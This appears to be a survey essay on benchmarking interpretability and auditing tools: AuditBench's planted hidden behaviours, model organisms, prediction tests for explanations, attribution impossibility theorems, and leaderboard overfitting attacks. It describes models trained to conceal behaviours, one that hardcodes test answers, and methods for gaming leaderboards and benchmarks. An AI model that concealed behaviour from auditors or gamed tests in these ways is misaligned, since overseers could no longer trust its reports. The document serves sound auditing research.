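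Tools that read or alter activations did worse than these batch tools, and their value depended on how the behaviour got into the model. On document-trained models with weaker concealment, success averaged 46.9% with five such tools and 40.2% with chat alone. On transcript-trained models with weaker concealment, they made almost no difference, and on models with stronger concealment, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 points. In the hardest group (transcripts and stronger concealment), no tool of any kind beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

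How well raw text completion works also depends heavily on how the behaviour was planted. The method found the behaviour in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of document-trained models. Since the four groups are the same size, the overall rate of 58.0% implies a success rate of only about 31% on the transcript-trained models. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour tends to produce similar documents when it continues raw text, but a model that picked up the behaviour some other way would have none to reproduce.

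### What a tool shows and what an agent does with it

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator. They ran each tool on fixed prompts and had a language model judge whether the output contained strong evidence of the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test didn't help the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

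Investigators often don't use a good tool when they have one. In two thirds of runs where single-prompt text completion was available, they never used it. The batch version reliably reveals some behaviours in document-trained models, but investigators given the single-prompt version succeeded on those same behaviours in only about 15% of runs.

A tool can also distract investigators. When the hidden behaviour was deferring to users, investigators found it in 41 of 64 runs with Petri's summaries, compared with 17 using chat alone. But when it was a strong concern for animal welfare, the summaries reduced successes from 60 to 37, because investigators relied on them and asked the model far fewer questions. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigators followed these false leads.

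Finally, an investigator can see the evidence and still not guess what it means. One model hardcodes the answers to test cases when it can't solve a programming problem. The active sparse autoencoder features were about competitive programming, which was the right area, but the investigators asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour.

A low score on AuditBench is therefore weak evidence that a tool's output contains nothing useful. A stronger investigator might make better use of the same output, and the ranking of tools could change. For the same reason, developers can raise a tool's score by presenting its output better. This is legitimate if the goal is to help investigators, but the higher score is weak evidence that the underlying explanation has improved.

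The batch tools have another advantage because tool outputs don't count toward the investigator's 25,000-token limit. A single call can return the model's answers to 100 prompts and use almost none of that limit. Some of the batch tools' lead may come from this extra sampling, and a comparison at equal compute would show how much.

Sheshadri and colleagues' main example of sparse autoencoders helping also warrants some caution. On a model that is sceptical of AI regulation, investigators succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the autoencoder. But the researchers had tuned the tools on 12 models, including this one, and they picked the example from 672 combinations of tool and model. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, did better on the same model, with 14 successes.

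### How well could an empty submission do?

AuditBench counts a run as a success if any of the ten guesses is right, and there are only 14 behaviours. An investigator that always listed ten of them would succeed on 10/14 of the models, or 71%, without asking any questions, well above the best tool's 58.0%. The published results don't have this problem, because the investigator never sees the list. But the list is public, so a future investigator could have learned it in training, and a developer could build hints about the 14 behaviours into a tool. Using new behaviours for each round, or allowing fewer guesses, would lower the score an investigator could get this way.

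The scoring doesn't penalise false alarms either, since all 56 models have something to find. A tool that makes every model look suspicious would mislead people who audit normal models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included normal models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that had learned to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two normal ones. Two normal models are too few to be reassuring, because an auditor who wrongly flagged half of all normal models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

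Some developers now train their tools directly on planted-behaviour models. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) uses such models to train an add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned, and reports the best results so far on AuditBench. The AuditBench models differ in behaviour and training from those the add-on learned from, so memorisation alone can't explain its success. But when *WaXup* (2026) trained a similar tool on 520 planted-behaviour models, the tool soon memorised them. Its AuditBench score peaked after about 300 training steps, then fell slightly.

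### Traces that the planting leaves behind

Training a model on one narrow subject changes it in ways that can be detected even when the input is unrelated to that subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on 33 models with planted behaviours.

1. They ran the altered model and the original on 10,000 unrelated texts.
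2. They subtracted the original's activations from the altered model's at each of the first five word positions, and averaged the results.
3. They translated this average difference into the words it most resembled.
4. They also added the difference to the altered model's activations while it answered ordinary questions.

One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. The activation difference translated into words such as "culinary", and adding it to the model's activations made the model respond to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about a cake-baking method. An agent given these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject of the training as an agent that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying the details.

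Much of the tool's apparent success may come from how the behaviour was planted. The training texts all shared one subject, so training biased the model towards that subject all the time. A behaviour learned from a small part of a huge and varied training set probably wouldn't leave such a clear trace.

### One behaviour planted seven ways

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the planting method matters. They made 61 planted-behaviour models (commonly called "model organisms") with three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions.

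Szablewski and colleagues planted each behaviour in seven ways. Six train a finished model further on example chats, documents, or pairs of better and worse answers, each with or without an equal amount of unrelated text. The seventh works the behaviour into the original training. The makers of one of the two base models had published all its training data, so the researchers could repeat the stage that uses pairs of answers, with some of the pairs changed to fit the behaviour.

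Some methods may plant a behaviour more strongly than others, so the researchers adjusted the training until all models given the same behaviour showed it about equally often. Nearly all were within six percentage points of the model whose original training had been altered. The researchers also left out a group of models whose behaviour was too easy to spot from ordinary outputs.

Large differences remained in how easy different versions of a behaviour were to read with each tool. The tools were activation oracles, steering, and two "lenses" that translate activations into words. The order of the planting methods from easiest to hardest to read changed between behaviours, tools, and sometimes base models. Most consistently, behaviours worked into the original training were among the hardest to find.

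Planting the submarine behaviour again with newly generated training text generally made the lens and steering results worse, although the models mentioned submarines just as often. Changing only the order of the training data made little difference, so the gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, but this was checked only for the cake behaviour.

Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 "student" models on the outputs of planted or specially prompted "teacher" models, always using a different base model for the student. The students learned the behaviour without ever seeing the text used to plant it. These are the average success rates with activation oracles:

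| Models | Behaviour identified |
|---|---|
| Planted directly, all methods | 41.1% |
| Behaviour worked into the original training | 10.8% |
| Students of planted models, all methods | 16.3% |
| Students of models trained on example chats | 28.9% |
| Students of models trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of models trained on pairs of answers | 5.6% |

A developer who tested an activation oracle only on models with directly planted behaviours would rate it much higher than one who tested it on student models, even though the behaviours would be the same and about equally strong.

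The study doesn't show which of the four tools is best, because it scores them on different scales. Its models also have only about a billion parameters, and its behaviours are harmless. Larger models with more complex behaviours might give more consistent results, although a tool's value still depended on the planting method in AuditBench, whose models are about 70 times larger.

### Does adding unrelated text remove the traces?

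Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace, though it sometimes also made the behaviour harder to plant. Szablewski and colleagues made eight comparisons with activation oracles and got much less consistent results. Mixing made the behaviour clearly harder to find in two comparisons, clearly easier in two, and about as easy in four. They had kept the strength of the behaviour equal, so the effect Minder and colleagues found may have come partly from weakening the behaviour itself.

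Mixing can also leave a trace of its own. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) mixed general chat data into the training of medical models. They found that the models' written reasoning became less like the original model's in all six comparisons. One dataset contained many bulleted answers, and the models trained on it started to write their reasoning in bullet points. Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data without a specific reason. Their models had almost no readable trace in the activations to begin with, so this doesn't rule out mixing for models that do have one.

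### Checking the planted models

Wang and colleagues propose that designers check each planted-behaviour model against the original before using it to test tools. The table summarises their criteria.

| Requirement | Measure | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour is there | How often it appears with its trigger, and without it | Often with, rarely without |
| Abilities are intact | Scores on knowledge tests and on chat quality | Same as the original |
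| Written reasoning is natural | How often a judge can tell it from the original's | 50%, the same as guessing |
| Activations are natural | Share of words, translated from the activation difference, that relate to the planted behaviour | 0% |

Existing models often fail these checks. Pando is a public set of models with hidden rules for yes/no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. On 80 of these models, chat quality was 85.7% of the original's, but the natural reasoning score was 46.7%. When Wang and colleagues planted the same rules using pairs of better and worse answers, both scores recovered substantially.

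This kind of damage can make a tool look worse than it is. The logit lens, one of the lenses mentioned above, improved most on the Pando models whose abilities recovered most with the new training. Among 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, it also did better on those with higher knowledge scores (a correlation of 0.76). Traces of the planting, by contrast, help a tool, so unrealistic models can make it look either better or worse than it is.

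Wang and colleagues also found a less simple relationship when they planted three biases in medical models, including one towards choosing lower doses for Asian patients. A lens revealed more about the dosing bias in models with better medical knowledge, but in models with better chat quality it revealed less about a bias towards diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis. These results are all correlations, so they don't show that repairing a model changes what a tool can find.

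To repair a model, Wang and colleagues recommend averaging its weights with the original's:

$$W = (1 - q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{planted}}$$

A smaller $q$ brings the model closer to the original. In the example described, the behaviour was as frequent at $q = 0.8$ as at $q = 1$, but too rare at $q = 0.6$ and below. Designers can therefore undo some of the damage without losing the behaviour, as long as they measure both.

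Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Goodhart's law may apply to their own criteria, since someone could optimise a model to pass the checks without making it realistic. The check on activations is also very similar to Minder and colleagues' tool, so a benchmark that discards every model that fails it will discard the models on which that tool works best. Designers who want to compare this tool with others should report the result of the check but not use it to select models.

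### What a benchmark should vary

The planting method matters most. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models made in several ways, including student models and, where possible, models that learned the behaviour during their original training. They also recommend keeping the behaviour equally strong across versions and reporting its strength. Designers should hide at least one planting method from tool developers until the final test, so that a tool specialised in detecting traces of document training, for example, loses its advantage.

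Designers should also vary the base model, the source of the training text and the strength of concealment, because all of these affected the results above. They should test tools with and without access to the original model. The best results in *The Model Organism Lottery* generally relied on comparing the altered model with the original, and auditors of a real model may have no suitable version to compare it with.

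An average over all these conditions can still reward a tool that does well on only some of them, as AuditBench's figure for raw text completion shows. Publishing a separate result for each planting method reveals this. If a benchmark needs a single number, it could use a tool's worst result across methods, which would be harder to raise by exploiting one kind of trace but also noisier.

None of this shows directly whether a tool has found the behaviour or only traces of the training data. Decoy models, trained on documents that describe a behaviour in some other, fictional system, could help. Some decoys will pick up the behaviour by accident, so designers would need to test each one before using it. If a tool reports the behaviour in a decoy that doesn't show it, the tool is detecting traces of the documents. A fair decoy also has to resemble the real planted models closely in every other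 way.

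## Testing whether an explanation predicts what the model will do

A benchmark can also score explanations by their usefulness, without planting anything in the model. In a prediction test, a forecaster sees a model's answer to one input and predicts its answer to a changed version of that input. The score is how much better the forecasts are with the explanation than without it.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect the model to say that penguins can fly. If it says they can't, the explanation was misleading. Chen and colleagues found that language models' explanations often led to wrong expectations like this, and that more plausible explanations were no more reliable.

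### The gain over a baseline

Forecasters can often guess a model's answer without any explanation, so accuracy alone says little. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use two scores that correct for this. With $A$ for the share of correct forecasts,

$$\text{gain} = A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}, \qquad \text{normalised gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

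Suppose a forecaster predicts 80 of 100 answers correctly without explanations and 86 with them. The gain is 6 points, and the normalised gain is 6/20, or 0.3, because there were 20 errors to fix. With a baseline of 98, one more correct forecast would give a normalised gain of 0.5, so the normalised gain is very noisy when the baseline is high.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models on yes/no decisions about table data, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five language models, in some cases the same as those tested, forecast each model's decisions on changed inputs. Each changed input was a real record that differed from the original in at most two features. Every model's explanations improved the forecasts, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, with normalised gains of 0.11 to 0.37.

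As a control, forecasters received explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer. These helped less than the model's own explanations, even when the other model was stronger, so the gain probably doesn't come only from general information about heart disease.

Some explanations were badly wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the genders.

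### Behaviours found in ordinary conversations

In August 2026, *Would this change your answer?* applied the prediction test to tools that read a model's activations. The researchers looked for strange behaviours that nobody had planted.

1. They ran the target model 30 times on each of 4,714 prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged unexpected behaviours that appeared in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt.
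3. An agent edited the prompt to test possible causes, usually 10 to 15 times per behaviour, and measured how often the behaviour occurred in 30 new responses each time.
4. A judge checked whether these experiments supported the agent's explanation, and the researchers dropped the weaker investigations.
5. They turned up to four experiments per behaviour into claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counted as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15.

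For example, Gemma-3-27B had to explain some code containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The function returns values from 2 to 11 when its inputs are 10 and 2, but Gemma said 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. It made this mistake in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the inputs `a` and `b`, so the claim that renaming them matters is true. The false claims also came from ideas the agent had thought worth testing, so a forecaster can't spot them just by rejecting absurd claims.

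The researchers then removed claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, and results they couldn't reproduce. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

The main forecaster was Claude Opus 4.8, which read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. It did so with the conversation alone, and again with up to five calls to one of three tools. The tools were an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder with descriptions of its features, and a natural-language autoencoder, which is a model trained to describe an activation in ordinary words. The table shows the chance that the forecaster gave a higher probability to a random true claim than to a random false one, where guessing scores 0.5.

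| Forecaster | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any forecaster, and two tools made Gemini's forecasts clearly worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 adjust the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, and it found no improvement. This is modest evidence that the score is hard to raise by tuning, although the search changed only how the forecaster used the tools, not the tools themselves.

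The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never described one as causing the other. The natural-language autoencoder's output did so for only 3 of 479 true claims. Reading that output also made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the two changes roughly cancelled out.

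The same kinds of tools had helped in auditing games. The researchers attribute this to the traces that planting a behaviour leaves in the model's activations. When nobody planted the behaviour, its cause is usually something in the prompt, which the forecaster can already read.

This is good evidence against relying on planted behaviours alone, but the test may favour the forecaster that only reads the conversation. An agent found every cause by reading and editing text, so causes that are hard to guess from text are probably under-represented. Removing the filters didn't change the result, but doing so wouldn't correct this bias. The researchers acknowledge that the tools matter most for questions that no prompt edit can settle, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested. They also didn't test methods that analyse weights or circuits.

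They tested self-explanations, and their results contrast with those of Mayne and colleagues. The explanations of two Qwen models did not help forecasters. After the models were trained on the agent's explanations, their own explanations helped weak forecasters but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The difference may come from the task, since a table with a few features is much easier to explain than a long conversation.

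### Where gaming can still enter

The answer key is hard to fake because the evaluator gets it by running the model on the changed input, without relying on people's opinions or a second model trained to imitate the first. The forecasts are easier to manipulate. The test can use complete, realistic inputs, which avoids most of the problems with deleted words and blanked pixels.

Developers can prepare for the test if they can predict how the inputs will change. Suppose each patient record has eight features with four possible values each. There are only 24 ways to change one feature, so an explanation could list the model's answer to all 24 and get a perfect score without giving a reason. Allowing changes to two features adds 252 cases, which makes a list impractical if the benchmark also limits the explanation's length.

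An explanation doesn't help the forecaster by stating the model's original answer, because the forecaster sees that answer in both conditions. This avoids the simplest form of the leak that leakage-adjusted simulatability tries to correct. An explanation that states the model's answers to the changed inputs helps a great deal, so we can't tell from the gain whether the explanation conveys an understanding of the model or only lists its outputs.

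Training on a predictable type of change can also produce narrow improvements. According to *Would this change your answer?*, a method by Hase and Potts gained 35 points on tests with hints planted in the prompt, but only 2 points on more general benchmark questions.

A benchmark's results also depend on the choice of forecaster. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared several ways of changing yes/no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" Explanations raised a weaker forecaster's accuracy by about 30 points on average and a stronger one's by about 15, because the stronger one could already predict more of the answers. The best type of change also depended on the forecaster. Replacing a key term with a related one worked well for the weaker forecaster, while changing words like "all" to "some" worked well for the stronger one.

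An evaluator could therefore double the apparent benefit of an explanation by choosing a weaker forecaster. Part of the gain may also have come from forecasters being more willing to guess. On one set of questions, the weaker forecaster was right only 40.5% of the time without explanations, worse than flipping a coin, probably because it could decline to answer. If so, even an empty explanation might raise the score by making the forecaster more confident. Giving forecasters explanations from other questions would test this, as would requiring an answer every time.

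A submitter who controls the model can adapt Slack and colleagues' trick. A lender could build a model that applies a simple income rule only to benchmark inputs, then submit that rule as the explanation. Forecasts based on the rule would be nearly perfect on the benchmark but wrong about real applicants. Using real records as the changed inputs makes it harder for the model to detect them, but it is safer for the organisers to choose the model.

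Forecasters also must not be able to run the model, or the score will measure their access to it. *Would this change your answer?* banned altering activations because that can come close to running the experiment. But nobody knows the highest achievable score under this restriction, because some answers may be impossible to predict without running the model.

### Why SHAP and integrated gradients can fail

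Some widely used methods are not guaranteed to pass a prediction test, even when they compute exactly what they should. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods with two properties, which SHAP and integrated gradients both have under ordinary conditions.

A method is complete if its importance numbers $\Phi_j$ add up to the difference between the model's output on the input $x$ and its average output on a baseline, such as the training data:

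$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, each feature gets the importance it would have if its own function were the whole model. For such models, the two properties together leave only one possible answer:

$$\Phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$$

This formula compares the feature's current value with the baseline. It contains no information about what happens when the feature changes slightly.

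Suppose a loan applicant has a credit score of 600 and wants to know whether raising it to 620 would help. The explanation compares this applicant with a baseline applicant whose score is 500. Two models both give a 0.5 chance of approval at 600 and 0.3 at 500, so the credit score gets an importance of 0.2 in both. But at 620 the chance rises to 0.55 in one model and falls to 0.45 in the other. The applicant can't tell from the importance number which model the lender uses.

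The proof generalises this example. Bilodeau and colleagues take any two ways a model might behave near the input, then adjust the model further away until the importance number is the same in both cases. Any rule that uses only that number must treat the two models alike. Let specificity be the rule's lowest chance of being right among models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity its lowest chance among models with the second. Then

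$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

and a coin flip already achieves a total of 1.

The proof requires a baseline that includes values outside the neighbourhood in question, and a class of models flexible enough to make the adjustment. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough. The problem does not arise if the model is known to be linear, and for very small changes the plain gradient gives the right answer. Limiting how steeply the output can change does not solve the problem for SHAP or integrated gradients.

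The most direct solution is to run the model on many changed inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether a model reacts to small changes in ten features, with no false alarms and at least a 90% chance of detecting a reaction. This assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

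The theorem concerns the worst case, so these methods may still work on the models that training usually produces. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, using each method to predict whether increasing or decreasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the model was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image results are less worrying, because each feature was a single pixel and people rarely ask about one pixel.

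Even a perfect match to exact Shapley values, which XAI-Bench rewards, might give the loan applicant no useful advice.

### Ranking correlated features

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, describe a different conflict. Their work is a May 2026 preprint by three independent researchers. They prove that when features are correlated and retraining can reverse their order of importance, no ranking can have all three of these properties:

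- It is faithful, meaning that it follows the order of each model's importance numbers.
- It is stable, meaning that it stays the same when someone retrains the model.
- It is complete, which here means that it ranks every pair of features without ties. This is unrelated to the completeness of SHAP.

For the proof, suppose one training run makes income more important than debt, and another does the reverse. A faithful ranking has to change between the two models, so it can't also be stable. Only a tie between the two features would avoid this conflict, and a complete ranking doesn't allow ties.

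Caraker and colleagues checked their proofs by computer, which makes errors in the logic unlikely but doesn't show how often retraining reverses the order in practice. They report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, but this figure needs independent confirmation. They also wrongly state in the preprint that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity can't coexist, when SHAP has both.

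One recommendation is to average importance scores over at least 25 retrained models and report ties where the order is unclear. This is sensible for learning which features matter to models of a given kind, but not for explaining a particular model's decision.

A leaderboard that rewards stability under retraining is easy to cheat, because a method that ignores the model and always ranks income first is perfectly stable.

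### Choosing the question before the score

Bilodeau and colleagues advise researchers to define the task precisely before choosing a method. The same applies to benchmarks, because each question needs its own test.

| Question | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Would a higher credit score get this loan approved? | Forecast the same model's decisions at higher scores |
| Does the classifier use a watermark on the X-ray? | Forecast its output when only the watermark changes |
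| Which features matter to models trained on this data? | Compare with the average over many retrained models |
| How does the network compute its answer? | Compare with a known circuit |

The last question needs a different kind of test because a correct prediction doesn't show how the network computed its answer. *Would this change your answer?* therefore defines an explanation as a claim about behaviour, not internal computation.

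Prediction tests also suit some tasks better than others. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that explanations helped people predict a model's news summaries, but that there was much more room for improvement with its medical suggestions. They suggest that the test may work better for skills than for knowledge. An example that Mayne and colleagues take from Chen and colleagues shows why. A model says that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains that it compared their weights. To predict whether the model will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the forecaster also has to know what the model believes a dollar bill weighs. A wrong forecast would lower the explanation's score even if the model did compare the weights.

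## Held-out tests and limits on feedback

Organisers often keep test data secret to stop entrants from tuning to it. Entrants submit their work, and the organisers score it on the hidden data and post the score on a leaderboard. This works well for a single submission, but if entrants can see their score and try again, they learn a little about the hidden data from each score.

### How scores leak the answers

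*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how much someone can raise their score using only the scores of earlier submissions. It studies Kaggle competitions, where entrants receive test inputs without labels and submit a list of predicted labels. Kaggle scores each list on one part of the test data and shows the result on a public leaderboard. It uses the other part only once, for the final ranking.

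Suppose the public leaderboard uses 1,000 yes/no questions. The attack has four steps.

1. Submit many lists of random answers.
2. Record the score of each list.
3. Keep the lists that got at least half of the questions right.
4. For each question, take the majority answer among those lists, and submit the result.

A random list gets 500 answers right on average, with a standard deviation of about 16. The lists that survive step 3 average about 513, so each of their answers has a 51.3% chance of being right. A majority vote combines these small advantages. With 1,000 random lists, about 500 survive, and their majority vote gets roughly 71% of the answers right.

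*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) also uses the bad lists, by reversing every answer in them. In a simulation with 1,000 questions, this raised the score from 50% to about 80% within 1,000 submissions.

The attacker hasn't learned anything about the task. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the leaderboard used 4,000 of 12,000 labels, and the winning list was still no better than random on the other 8,000. Kaggle rounds scores to five decimal places, but this doesn't stop the attack, because the scores of random lists on 4,000 questions typically differ from 50% by nearly a percentage point.

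Hiding the scores and showing only exact ranks doesn't help either. Zheng describes an attacker with two accounts who submits a random list of answers from the first account, then the same list with one answer changed from the second. Whichever account ranks higher has the right answer to that question. The attacker then copies the better list, changes another answer, and submits it from the lower-ranked account to see whether that account overtakes the other. Repeating this eventually produces a perfect score.

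### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, an algorithm called the Ladder, withholds most of the feedback. The organisers choose a margin $\eta$, such as 0.01, and keep a record of each team's best published error rate.

1. When a submission arrives, compute its error rate on the hidden data.
2. If this beats the team's published best by more than $\eta$, round it to the nearest multiple of $\eta$ and publish it as the new best. A team's first submission always counts as an improvement.
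3. Otherwise, show the old best again.

Most random lists don't beat the previous best by the margin, so the attacker can't tell which of them were slightly better than chance. The published error rate can also fall only about $1/\eta$ times, where $\eta$ is the margin, so a margin of 0.01 allows about 100 updates however many submissions a team makes.

The guarantee concerns the gap between the published best and the true error rate of the team's best submission so far. For $k$ submissions and $n$ test questions, a suitable margin keeps the largest such gap, with high probability, to

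$$O\left(\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}\right)$$

On an ordinary leaderboard, the majority-vote attack produces a gap that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{k/n}$. Increasing the number of submissions from a thousand to a million multiplies that expression by about 32, although the gap itself can't exceed one half. With 1,000 questions, the same increase raises the Ladder's bound by only about 14%.

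However, the guarantee requires a lot of data. Zheng estimates that an error of 0.01 would take about a million test questions, ignoring constants and logarithms. By the same estimate, 1,000 questions give an error of about 0.1. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improves on this by adding random noise to the comparison and to the published scores. With $n$ questions, the error then shrinks as $n^{-0.4}$ instead of $n^{-1/3}$, so by the same estimate, 100,000 questions would be enough for an error of 0.01. Hardt also presents an attack that strongly biases the original Ladder but doesn't work against the noisy version.

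Blum and Hardt also tried to remove the need to choose a margin by requiring each submission to beat the previous best by more than one standard error of the difference between them. A fixed margin is safer, because Zheng found a way around this rule. The attacker submits a list that is half "yes" and half "no", then swaps one "yes" with one "no" in each new submission. A swap that corrects two answers lowers the error rate by $2/n$. The two lists are nearly identical, so the standard error is only about $1.4/n$, and the leaderboard publishes the improvement.

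All this describes the worst case, and honest entrants may do much less damage. When Blum and Hardt reran a real Kaggle competition with 200 teams and 1,785 valid submissions, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard, because there had been little overfitting to correct. They suggest that people who use a test set only to check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are, in effect, already following the Ladder's rule.

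### Many accounts

The guarantee for each team assumes that the team has only one account. Zheng extends the analysis to $M$ accounts, and the bound becomes

$$O\left(\left(\frac{M \log k}{n}\right)^{1/3}\right)$$

The number of submissions is inside the logarithm but the number of accounts isn't. If an attacker opens a new account for every submission, they always get a score back, and the Ladder protects no better than an ordinary leaderboard. Blum and Hardt mention a more conservative design that doesn't need the assumption. It uses one Ladder for each rank on the leaderboard instead of one for each team.

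Banning extra accounts may not be enough in research, because groups read each other's papers and build on whatever scored well. Together, they can get as much feedback from the held-out test as one entrant with hundreds of accounts, even if everyone follows the rules.

### Reporting the best of many tries

Entrants can also benefit from luck without using feedback to design the next attempt, by submitting many variants and publishing only the best result. If the variants are equally good and their scores differ only by normally distributed noise, the expected lead of the best score over the average score is as follows.

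| Variants tried | Expected lead, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

The figure of 27 comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study of Chatbot Arena. On this website, people enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a rating for each model. The study found that some companies could test several models privately and decide which one to release. It counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, ten from Google and none from academic labs.

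To measure the effect of luck, they submitted the same model twice without telling the site. The site rated the two copies 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. The published margins of error were about ±20 points. If these are 95% intervals, the standard deviation is about 10 points, so the highest-rated of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average.

Real variants also differ in quality. When Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model, they were rated 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. In their simulation, testing 20 variants raised the expected best rating by about 50 points, though their summary of the simulation gives about 100 points for ten variants, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. Part of such a gain can be legitimate, because the company may have picked a variant that voters truly prefer.

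Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said they began the study after noticing that the site showed one of their models less often than competitors' models.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it would state explicitly that all providers may test several variants before release. It also argued that selection bias "vanishes rapidly" as new votes come in. LMArena said it would mark a released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes if its provider had tested more than ten variants in parallel. According to The Decoder, LMArena emphasised that only the publicly released model enters the rankings, and disputed that submitting more variants automatically gives an advantage.

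The operators are right that fresh votes remove luck, but a rating that combines 2,000 votes from before release with 2,000 fresh ones keeps about half of the lead that came from luck. A provider that tests exactly ten variants also avoids the provisional label, although the expected lead from ten variants is three quarters of the lead from 27. Discarding the votes from before release would solve both problems.

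The software developer Simon Willison thought the operators' first reply, on Twitter, missed the main point. Companies that can hide their weaker results have a strong incentive to game the site, and the public loses useful information about how well those companies are doing. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score, with no option to retract, and limiting each provider to a few private variants at a time, such as three.

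Fresh votes also can't correct for models that fit the site's particular voters and prompts. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test of similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks.

The same arithmetic applies to explanation scores. In Chanin's reseeding test on sparse autoencoders, one-feature probing scores had a standard deviation of 0.009, so the best of 27 evaluation runs would score about 0.018 above average by luck. Researchers can easily remove this gain by scoring the chosen version again on fresh data and reporting only the new score. They should also say how many versions they tried.

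### What the private tests in MIB protect

Each task in the circuit track of *MIB* has a training set for finding circuits, a validation set for tuning, a public test set for quick checks, and a private test set for the leaderboard. The private sets contain 1,000 John-and-Mary sentences, 1,000 problems for each of two kinds of arithmetic, 1,188 easy and 586 hard school science questions, and 50 questions about colours.

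Entrants submit their circuits through a portal. For the other track, they upload code that turns one of the model's hidden vectors into features, and say which features represent a given concept.

One such concept is the carried 1 in addition. Adding 17 + 25 requires a carry because the units add up to 12, while 30 + 47 requires none. The evaluator measures interchange intervention accuracy, as in InterpBench. It runs the model on 17 + 25 with the supposed carry features set to their values from 30 + 47. If those features do represent the carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

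On the circuit track, the best method on average was a version of EAP-IG that takes gradients at several points between the original and counterfactual inputs. On the other track, the best was distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains its features to pass this kind of replacement test. DAS did well on multiple-choice questions, but for the carried 1 it averaged only 54% on Llama 3.1 and 31% on Gemma 2, which was no better than chance. These models may not represent the carried 1 as a separate variable.

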